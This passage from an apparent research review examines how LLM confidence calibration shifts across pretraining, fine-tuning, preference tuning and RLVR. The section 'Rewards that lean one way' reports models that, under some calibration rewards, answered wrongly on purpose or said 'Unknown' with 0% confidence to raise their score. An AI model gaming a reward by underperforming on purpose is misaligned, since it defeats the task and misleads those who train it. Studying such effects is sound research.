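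| Objective | Confidence in a single answer | Overestimation of a test score | Overprecision about a number | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (pretraining, supervised fine-tuning) | Token probability; sampled-answer confidence if the model can predict its own answers | No | Only in the spread of sampled numbers | No |
| Preference tuning (RLHF, DPO) | No | No | No | No |
| Correctness reward (RLVR) | No | No | No | No |
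| Correctness minus squared error | Stated confidence | No | No | No |
| Abstention penalty at one threshold | Only whether confidence is above or below the threshold | No | No | No |

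## Released models compared stage by stage

The theory gives a reason to expect calibrated confidence after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but none to expect it after preference tuning or RLVR. The easiest way to check this is to compare the published checkpoints of a single model.

Comparing two checkpoints can show that confidence changed, but not why, because the training examples, typical response length and objective all change at once when a developer moves from supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning. The studies below measured only confidence in single answers. None had a model predict its test score or compare itself with others, so they provide no evidence about overplacement.

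### Base models and their instruct versions

The largest comparison is by Nakkiran and colleagues, who ran more than 650 evaluations to test their theorem's predictions. They tested both base and "instruct" versions (the ones developers release for chat) of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and other models, with between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two math datasets (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). The researchers measured sampled-answer confidence by putting five worked examples in each prompt, sampling 50 responses per question and grouping the responses by meaning.

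Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case, whether they replied in a word or in a full sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. In earlier work on multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the token probabilities of base models became better calibrated as the models grew.

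Many of the instruct models were overconfident, but how overconfident a model can be depends on how hard the test is, because confidence can't exceed 100%. A model that is right on 95% of questions can be at most 5 points too confident on average, while one that is right on 20% can be 80 points too confident. An easy test can therefore hide most of a training stage's effect on overconfidence.

Models were no longer well calibrated on the math problems when they reasoned in writing, and base models became underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 go wrong in different ways. The most common answer is right, but its sampled-answer confidence is only 60%. If this happens on most problems, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it. Instruct models that reasoned in writing were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on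 OpenMathInstruct-2. In a controlled comparison, *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that the training method that gave the most useful confidence depended on whether researchers measured confidence before, during or after the reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their rule that a base model should be calibrated if a small add-on can predict the spread of its answers. They used Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes answering GSM8K questions, and the models whose add-ons predicted the spread more accurately were better calibrated.

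An instruct model has usually been through several training stages, so comparing it with its base model can't show which stage made calibration worse. To separate the stages in one lineage, the researchers compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions of Zephyr, a chat model built on it. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other had supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. This result is consistent with the theory, but it comes from a single lineage.

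### From supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, made the same comparison in four lineages whose developers published the checkpoints from each stage: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The paper is mainly about whether models follow a stated scoring rule, but it also includes a test of token probability on 500 multiple-choice questions. Moon presented each question four times with the options in a different order, rescaled the probabilities of the four letters to sum to 1, and subtracted accuracy from the average probability of the chosen option.

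| | Overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 18.4 points | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 10.3 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 18.9 | 25.2 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM3 | 16.0 | 25.4 | 23.0 |

Between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, overconfidence rose in all four lineages, by 9.3 points on average (95% interval 8.4 to 10.1). Accuracy fell by only half a point, which was not distinguishable from zero, so the models became more confident in answers that were about as good as before.

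The final stage added less overconfidence. For OLMo 3, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, this stage was RLVR, and overconfidence rose by another 1 to 3 points. SmolLM3's final stage merged several sets of weights, and overconfidence fell.

To identify the kind of change, Moon applied temperature scaling at each stage. The fitted constant was 1.5 to 1.8 times as large after preference tuning as before it, so the probabilities had become more extreme by roughly that factor. On a question with two options, multiplying a model's output scores by 1.6 turns a probability of 70% into 80%, and 90% into 97%. The favoured option stays the same, and dividing the scores by 1.6 restores the original probabilities.

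If preference tuning had done nothing else, one constant should undo all of the damage. It very nearly did:

| Change from supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +0.084 | −0.006 | −0.015 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.129 | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| Tulu 3 | +0.062 | +0.006 | −0.016 |
| SmolLM3 | +0.086 | −0.015 | +0.007 |

The near-constant AUROC means the probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. So preference tuning appears to have sharpened the models' probabilities without removing the information about which answers were right. Moon notes that Kadavath and colleagues saw something similar in 2022, when RLHF-trained models looked miscalibrated until the researchers tuned a single temperature.

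The theory doesn't require the change to be this simple. The KL formula amounts to a change of temperature only if the reward rises linearly with the logarithm of the starting probability, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

The supervised checkpoints are harder to reconcile with the theory, because they were trained with log loss yet were already 10 to 19 points overconfident. The multiple-choice questions may not have resembled the fine-tuning data closely enough. The models may also have overfit. If a model is trained on the same examples too many times, its loss on them keeps falling while its loss on new questions rises. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the overconfidence of some image classifiers this way. Moon's stage comparison begins with the supervised checkpoints, so we can't tell from it how much of the overconfidence was there before fine-tuning.

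The four lineages are also not independent. OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 share nearly the same recipe after pretraining, and their preference data come from the same source as SmolLM3's. Grouping the lineages by source of preference data leaves two estimates, 7.8 and 9.7 points. Moon describes the comparisons between stages as observational.

A model may also be about to write something other than a letter. For the preference-tuned Tulu 3, the four letters together had less than half of the total probability in 37% of presentations. Restricting the analysis to questions where the letters had at least half at both stages left the average increase at 9.3 points, but Tulu 3's own estimate then uses only 125 of the 500 questions.

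### Confident errors from base model to RLVR

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Tulu 3 through every stage of training, starting with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked each checkpoint 22,267 short factual questions and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
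|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% of questions | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, which the paper emphasises, and confident right answers became nearly four times as common. Because both increased, the last column, calculated from the other two, is a better guide to how far a user could trust a confident answer. The error rate among confident answers roughly tripled. Most of that increase happened by the end of DPO, and RLVR added a little more, which agrees with Moon's results for the same lineage.

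A mean of 0.95 doesn't imply a 95% chance of being right. If an answer has three word-pieces, each with a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.86. A calibrated model could therefore be wrong on as many as 14% of such answers, so the 13% in the last row doesn't prove overconfidence. The evidence for overconfidence is the trend, in which the same score became a less reliable sign of a right answer.

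Answer length can badly distort this measure, as the paper's second lineage shows. That lineage starts with Mistral-7B and continues through two Zephyr checkpoints closely related to those Nakkiran and colleagues tested. The base model's answers averaged about 3 word-pieces, the supervised model's about 10 to 12, and the DPO model's about 30 to 40. After supervised fine-tuning, the share of questions with a confident right answer fell from 13% to 0.4%, and confident errors nearly disappeared too. The model had started to answer in sentences, which contain many words that could easily have been different. Grouping sampled answers by meaning avoids this problem.

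Huang and colleagues recognise this difficulty and offer the model's uncertainty about its first word-piece as a measure that length doesn't affect. This uncertainty fell at every stage in both lineages. However, a sentence often begins with "The", and a model can be sure of that word without being sure of the answer. The measure is more informative for Tulu 3, whose answers stayed at around 3 word-pieces throughout.

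Prompt format matters as well. Chat models normally receive a question inside special markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Huang and colleagues tested three instruct models with and without this formatting and compared each with its base model:

| Confident errors | Base model | Instruct model, plain prompt | Instruct model, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
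| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

With a plain prompt, the instruct models still made 51%, 15% and 34% of the extra errors, so for two of the three models most of the increase appeared only with the chat format. These counts don't support the paper's conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the increase. The split is approximate, because the base models' prompts included two worked examples that the instruct models' plain prompts lacked.

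The paper's tables are also inconsistent. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they list 38, 63 and 23 confident errors on what should be the same questions. Accuracy falls from the base to the instruct version in one table and rises in another. The results are useful for the direction of the change, which was the same in all five pairs of base and instruct models in the main comparison, but not for its size.

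One of Huang and colleagues' findings seems to contradict Moon's. They measured how much ten sampled answers to a question differed in meaning, and used this to separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.78 for base models but 0.51, barely better than chance, for instruct models. Sharpening could explain the drop even if no information was lost. If a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 99% and its answer to another 99.9%, it will usually produce ten identical samples for each. The difference is then visible in the token probabilities but not in the samples. If so, temperature scaling might recover the missing information.

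### Stated confidence before and after preference tuning

Preference tuning also appeared to raise stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared public checkpoints of Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF, and of Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The scores covered a fairly wide range before preference tuning and were concentrated at the top of the scale afterward.

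Higher confidence didn't always mean worse calibration. Leng and colleagues trained their own RLHF version of Llama-3-8B and wrote that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration. But when this model answered directly, its ECE was lower than the supervised model's on four of six tests. On the everyday-knowledge questions, ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173 while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. If the models were overconfident at every level of confidence, those figures imply that average stated confidence rose only from about 93% to 94%. Confidence was already so high that it had less room to rise than accuracy did.

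Moon's newer checkpoints don't show the 2024 pattern. The model answered 1,000 short factual questions, and after each answer Moon asked it for the probability that the answer was correct. The table gives the share of replies that stated 90% or more.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 98% | 97% | 93% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 97% | 84% |
| Tulu 3 | 99% | 98% | 99% |
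| SmolLM3 | 45% | 20% | 64% |

This share did not rise from supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning in any of the four lineages. In three of them, it was almost at its maximum before preference tuning began, although the checkpoints answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly. Those models' stated confidence was far too high, but preference tuning can't have caused this. Supervised fine-tuning may have taught them to state high numbers, or they may have done so from the start.

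A 90% cut-off can't register a move from 92% to 99%. Moon also calculated the model's expected stated confidence, using the probability it gave to each number it could have written. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, this figure became better at separating right answers from wrong ones in three of the four lineages. The largest gain was in OLMo 3, where AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

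Overconfidence in token probabilities rose by 9 points at the same stage where the share of very high stated confidence was flat or falling. The two results come from different sets of questions, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a developer who tracked only stated confidence in these models would have missed the rise.

### Bias in reward models and human raters

Leng and colleagues examined the reward model as a possible source of high stated confidence. They took pairs of responses in which one was known to be better and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. The reward model consistently scored the same response higher with a high number than with a low one, whether it was the better or the worse of the pair. A model trained with DPO, which can also be used to score responses, showed the same bias. When the better response had the low number and the worse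 one had the high number, both models scored the worse response higher much more often than they did without the numbers.

This bias can affect training directly only if the responses contain confidence scores, and most preference data contain none. To test its effect, Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the biased reward model. When Llama-3-8B answered directly, its ECE was higher than after ordinary RLHF on five of the six tests. On the everyday-knowledge questions, ECE rose from 0.173 to 0.222 and AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.51. A biased reward model can therefore make stated confidence both too high and nearly useless for finding errors. Leng and colleagues' remedies correct the reward for this bias.

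Ordinary responses contain hedged wording but not confidence scores, so a bias against hedging could act in any round of RLHF. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how nine models available in 2023, including versions of GPT, Llama 2 and Claude, express confidence in words. They asked each model 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 different prompts. The models rarely indicated how sure they were without being asked. Across the prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, a statement of certainty or both, 20% of responses expressed certainty, with phrases such as "I'm confident", and 14% expressed doubt.

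The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording carried some information, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong. Plain answers can also mislead. In a separate experiment, 25 participants relied on flat statements such as "The answer is…" almost 90% of the time, about as often as on explicit expressions of certainty.

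Zhou and colleagues then compared base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and the human judgements used to train the reward models, and identified RLHF as a major contributor to this overconfidence. The human raters were biased against responses that expressed uncertainty. A more accurate reward model would not remove this bias unless the judgements changed. Neither Moon nor Huang and colleagues tested reward models or raters, so it is unclear from their results whether the newer preference data have the same bias.

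## Experiments that train one model with different objectives

Released checkpoints differ in too many ways to show which objective changed a model's confidence. Controlled experiments isolate the objective's effect better by training copies of one starting model with different objectives on the same questions, then giving every copy the same confidence test. The experiments below measured models' confidence in single answers, not their predictions of their own test scores or of how they compare with others.

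### Fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same questions

Xie and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, for 1,600 steps each, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO and one with GRPO. GRPO is an RLVR algorithm that samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The training questions came from the same benchmarks as the tests. On four classification and multiple-choice tests, they measured confidence as the token probability of the label the model chose. On a math test and two versions of a trivia test, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.

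| Average over seven tests | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly did best. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but in their results, both methods lowered ECE and only DPO lowered AUROC. DPO's AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629 on the math test but barely changed on average across the other six tests.

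Higher accuracy can't fully explain the lower ECE after GRPO, though Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to it. On trivia questions without supporting documents, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy stayed at 54%. Averaged over the ten confidence bins they report, the model's confidence fell from 72% to 50%, which took it from 18 points overconfident to about 5 points underconfident.

The GRPO model's confidence had moved towards both extremes. In the five lowest bins, the model gave "Yes" a probability of about 1% or less, although between 14% and 44% of those answers were right. In the four highest bins, it gave "Yes" a probability of 100%, although between 79% and 96% were right. This happened because the researchers also rewarded the model for judging its own answers correctly. The model maximizes its reward by always replying "Yes" when an answer is more likely right than wrong,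 and always "No" otherwise. The reward therefore sharpens these judgments just as it sharpens answers. The best reply switches at 50%, which is roughly where Xie and colleagues saw confidence jump. Ordinary RLVR doesn't reward a model for judging itself, so this part of the experiment doesn't test the effect of ordinary RLVR.

Log loss on the same judgements trains the model to estimate how often "Yes" is the right reply. After supervised fine-tuning, confidence on the trivia questions was 12% in the lowest bin, where 5% of the answers were right, and 94% in the highest, where 98% were right. This made the score more useful in a system Xie and colleagues built, which looked up documents whenever confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of lookups from 25% to 31% with the starting model, and from 2% to 84% with the fine-tuned one.

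The comparison has several weaknesses. The starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so one copy just got more GRPO training. In the DPO pairs for math and trivia answers, the rejected response was an empty string, so those pairs taught the model to prefer a right answer over no answer, rather than over a wrong one. Because the test questions resembled the training questions, the experiment can't show whether the benefit of fine-tuning carries over to new tasks.

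Ordinary fine-tuning, without practice at judging answers, is less dependable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports on six models fine-tuned for translation, question answering and math. The researchers computed 12 confidence scores from token probabilities or from disagreement between samples. They measured discrimination with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is based on how quickly average quality rises as they discard low-confidence outputs. A ratio of 1 means quality rises as quickly as it would under a perfect ranking, and 0 means the ranking is no better than chance. Fine-tuning worsened the ratio in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and score, and improved it in 104. From one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next, the ratio fell by as much as 0.290.

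The almost even split may be an artefact. In all 18 combinations of model and task, average token probability and average token entropy changed by similar amounts in opposite directions, such as +0.209 and −0.208. Both are calculated from the same probabilities, but entropy is high when a model is uncertain. We would expect this pattern if the researchers had scored entropy without reversing its sign, and it also appears in several other scores. Token probability improved in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five declines were on math problems.

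The size of the swings doesn't depend on the sign. A change of 0.290 in one epoch means a developer who checks a confidence score and then continues training can't assume the score still works. Together, the two studies suggest that log loss gives good confidence in whatever the training examples teach the model to predict. Xie and colleagues' examples included verdicts on right and wrong answers, whereas ordinary examples contain only good answers.

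### Confidence before and after reasoning

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve math problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it was trained using GRPO and rewarded for right answers. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities at each token.

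The confidence score in this study is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the 20 most likely next word-pieces. If all 20 are equally likely, the score is 3.0. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 19 share the remaining 1%, the score is 7.2, because the unlikely candidates have very negative logarithms. The score measures how peaked the model's probabilities are. It can rank answers, but its calibration can't be measured because it doesn't estimate the chance of being right.

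The researchers checked whether the score at the first word-piece, before any reasoning, was higher on problems that the model went on to solve. After the reasoning, they averaged the score within each of 256 attempts at a problem, kept the 10% of attempts with the highest averages, and chose the answer by a vote among those attempts.

| | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
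|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

RL produced the worst signal before reasoning and the best one after it. The AUROC before reasoning was 0.320, which is still informative because reversing the order would give 0.680, higher than any other model in the table. After RL, the model's first-token probabilities were more peaked on problems it later failed. Before reasoning, the score may reflect little more than how fixed the model's opening phrase is.

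When confidence was used to filter finished attempts, only the RL model gained much. With supervised fine-tuning and distillation, voting among only the most confident attempts was less accurate than voting among all of them. In the distilled model, confidence even became higher in wrong attempts than in right ones towards the end. When confidence was used to stop bad attempts early, it was most reliable in the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for high-school students, stopping enough low-confidence attempts to reduce the generated text to 30% of the usual amount raised accuracy from 19% to 27%.

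These differences are based on few problems. Each AIME set has 30, and filtering raised the RL model's score by 6.7 points on the 2024 set and 11.4 on the 2025 set, or about five or six problems in all. It raised the score by 3.5 points on a set of 500 problems and did not improve it on the fourth test. The methods also differed in more than their objectives. Two of them gave the model a stronger model's solutions or probabilities, while RL gave it only a right-or-wrong signal.

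### Adding calibration to the reward

Neither GRPO nor RLHF, as developers usually run them, rewards a model for stating the right confidence. In 2024, Leng and colleagues tried to fix this within RLHF, where the reward model tended to favour high stated confidence whatever the quality of the response. One method retrained the reward model on responses with confidence scores attached, so that high confidence raised the score of the better response and lowered that of the worse one. The other left the reward model unchanged and compared each reward with a running average of past rewards, adding a bonus for high stated confidence when the response was above average and a penalty when it was below. Both methods reduced calibration error compared with ordinary RLHF, with similar performance. Neither needed an answer key, so both trained the model to match its stated confidence to the reward model's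 score for a response rather than to its correctness.

When answers can be checked automatically, developers can directly reward a model for stating confidence that matches its correctness. Damani and colleagues subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence from the correctness reward and compared training on this reward with plain RLVR. Both runs started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the answers to many questions would be uncertain. They tested the trained models on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

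| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Plain RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| **Six other datasets** | | | | |
| Base model | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Plain RLVR | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

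After plain RLVR, the model stated about 100% confidence on almost every answer, both on HotpotQA, which it was trained on, and on the other datasets. A model that always states 100% has a Brier score equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.5, and the RLVR model's figures match this on both sets of tests. If the base model was overconfident at every level, training raised its average stated confidence from about 93% to about 100%. Accuracy rose only on HotpotQA, where the 23-point gain more than made up for the extra confidence, so calibration seems to have improved there and worsened elsewhere.

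The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On the other datasets it halved the base model's calibration error to an ECE of 0.21, which is still large. The model trained this way also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this explains only a small part of the improvement. Without the analysis, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03, and asking the RLVR model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The comparison is still unfair to the RLVR model, which never practised stating confidence during training.

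Ma and colleagues argue that such a combined reward sacrifices accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems and averaged the results over five tests. Plain GRPO made stated confidence less informative, lowering AUROC from 0.609 to 0.532. The combined reward raised AUROC to 0.753 and cut ECE to 0.139, compared with 0.372 for GRPO, but its accuracy was 56.5%, compared with GRPO's 60.4%. Their own method, which applies the calibration reward only to the words that state the confidence, reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128.

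Most of that apparent loss of accuracy comes from the choice of baseline. GRPO's accuracy is 60.4% when the model doesn't have to state a confidence and 57.4% when it does. The starting model loses a similar amount. Compared with the fairer baseline of 57.4%, the combined reward lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. The larger drops are on small tests such as the 2024 AIME, where a 7-point difference is about two problems. On one set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%, while the decoupled method kept it at 31.4%.

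Ma and colleagues also report that overconfidence grew during plain GRPO, using a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Their printed formula means this measure can't exceed ECE, but their table gives 0.362 for it and 0.248 for ECE, so they must have calculated it some other way. Their clearer evidence is that average token-based confidence on the 2024 AIME rose from 88% to over 98%, but accuracy on the same problems rose by 15 points, so the average gap narrowed.

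On math problems, a later comparison did not reproduce the conflict between accuracy and calibration. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also trained Qwen3-8B with each method. Over eight math tests, accuracy was 64.2% with plain RLVR, 65.3% with the combined reward and 64.7% with the decoupled method. The decoupled method had a lower ECE than the combined reward (0.122 against 0.145) but also a lower AUROC (0.782 against 0.824). These results fit the algebra, which gives no general reason for accuracy and calibration to conflict. A conflict remains possible on programming problems, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

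Theory also predicts that a calibration reward leaves sharpening in place, because it scores the model's stated confidence and not the variety of its answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) provide a rough check in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, where they sampled repeatedly from copies of Qwen3-8B trained with and without the calibration reward. The reward did not consistently make the answers more varied. On a medical diagnosis task, the share of distinct answers was 0.50 with the reward and 0.62 without it, while on HotpotQA it was 0.62 with the reward and 0.59 without it. To get variety, they trained the model to list several different answers at once, with a confidence for each. On the diagnosis task, this raised the average number of correct diagnoses from 0.65 to 0.77, but the first answer on the list was right less often than a single answer had been.

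### Rewards that lean one way

A developer can also choose which direction of error costs more. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, designed a range of rewards that all have the same ideal outcome, a right answer with an accurate confidence, but penalise overstatement and understatement differently. In their "Brier-log hybrid", a right answer with stated confidence *c* earns *c* and a wrong one earns *c* + ln(1 − *c*). If the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

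*c* + (1 − *p*)·ln(1 − *c*)

This is highest at *c* = *p*, as it should be. But if *p* is 70%, stating 90% loses 0.130 compared with stating 70%, while stating 50% loses only 0.047.

| True chance 70% | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% | Pull downwards at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overconfidence-4" reward | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.23 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.58 |
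| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 29 |

The lopsided losses matter when the stated number varies from sample to sample, or when training stops early. If training worked perfectly, they wouldn't matter, even for a model that isn't sure of its own chance of being right, because the average reward depends only on the average chance. The last column gives the slope of the average reward for a model that states 99% but is right 70% of the time. Most models start out overconfident, so a steep slope there should correct them sooner.

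Tan and colleagues trained three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters with these rewards. As theory predicts, models trained with the correctness-only reward were generally the most overconfident, and overconfidence tended to shrink as the reward moved further from correctness alone. The exception was one model on one math dataset, where badly formatted answers distorted the accuracy figures.

They also tested rewards that theory says a model can exploit by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose the reward is correctness minus *twice* the squared error. An honest attempt with a chance *p* of success then earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. A deliberate mistake stated with 0% confidence earns 0. A model that maximises this reward should therefore give up on hard questions first, and on HotpotQA that is what happened:

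| Accuracy after training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the models learned to answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence. How far a model exploits such a reward is hard to predict. Doubling the squared error had almost no effect on accuracy in one math dataset but reduced it to nearly zero in another. In that second dataset, the Brier-log hybrid also cut accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%, although it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

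### Better calibration with worse discrimination

A calibration reward can also succeed in a way that is of little use. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 99% on 60 of them and gets 48 right, and states 90% on the other 40 and gets 12 right. It is far too confident, but its higher number does mark the better answers. Training could change its stated confidence in two ways without changing any answer:

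| Confidence stated on the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 90% (before training) | 0.354 | 0.346 | 0.75 | 0.254 |
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.360 |
| 80% and 30% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.75 | 0.420 |

Stating 60% every time removes the calibration error and improves the Brier score, but lowers AUROC to chance. Stating 59% on some answers and 61% on others, regardless of which are better, would have nearly the same effect. The last column shows the average reward, which is correctness minus squared error. The reward is highest in the third row, but nearly two-thirds of the possible gain comes from lowering confidence overall, which is much easier to learn.

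Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. During training, ECE fell, AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few different confidence levels. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard math test than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 10% lower.

In the final results, only one of the five calibration methods, C3RL, reduced discrimination. On the math tests, it improved ECE from 0.344 to 0.281 and the Brier score from 0.332 to 0.254, but AUROC fell from 0.719 to 0.684. The other four methods ended with a higher average AUROC than the starting model. They include Damani and colleagues' reward, whose average of 0.824 is hard to reconcile with the flat training curve. Calibration rewards can therefore reduce discrimination, but do not always do so.

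Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the numbers that a model states before this training begins. In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. RL learns only from what the model actually writes, so it has few chances to discover that a low number would have earned more. They show that the push towards any particular number is

(probability of writing it) × (its average reward − the current average reward)

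Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right. If the model writes "95%" in 99 of 100 samples and "40%" in the other one, the push towards "40%" is 0.003. If the model wrote the two equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong.

To fix this, they add a round of supervised fine-tuning before RL. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each one a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are correct, the correct responses get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. They choose training examples so that every target value appears equally often, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns to state the target confidence on all the responses, but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones. Because fine-tuning uses log loss, the model learns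 to reproduce this spread of targets, so it starts RL with a wide range of stated confidences.

This extra stage improved ECE, Brier score and AUROC for all five methods, on math and on eight tests of general reasoning. With Damani and colleagues' reward, AUROC on math rose from 0.824 to 0.863 and ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086. Average accuracy rose by slightly more than one point. Damani and colleagues had also tried a small fine-tuning stage before RL on math problems, using another model's analyses of uncertainty. It improved calibration and discrimination too, but accuracy on other kinds of questions was 44% with this stage and 51% without it. Wang and colleagues' version, which uses the model's own responses, avoided that loss.

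Without RL afterwards, though, the fine-tuning stage had the same problem it was meant to solve. On the general reasoning tests, it cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 and the Brier score from 0.452 to 0.292, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. Adding RL raised AUROC above the starting model's 0.657 with four of the five methods. The exception was C3RL, with which AUROC reached only 0.630, even though ECE had fallen to 0.174.

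## Experiments with abstention and penalties for wrong answers

A calibration reward trains a model to state the probability that its answer is right. Under a penalty for wrong answers, the model only has to decide whether to answer or decline. Researchers can describe the penalty in the prompt of a finished model, which tests whether the model can follow a rule it has just read, or they can train a model under the penalty, which changes the model itself. The experiments below measured decisions about single answers and did not ask models to predict their test scores, give intervals or compare themselves with others.

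If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and declining costs nothing, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above *t*. A model's average score is then

share of questions answered × (accuracy on those questions − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and *t* is 0.75, so a wrong answer costs 3 points:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Total score |
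|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | −100 |
| Declines 60 at random | 20 | 20 | 60 | −40 |
| Declines 60, mostly ones it would get wrong | 36 | 4 | 60 | +24 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Declining questions at random recovers 60 points, even though it doesn't show that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A better test is whether the model scores above zero, which it could get by never answering.

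### Stating the penalty in the prompt

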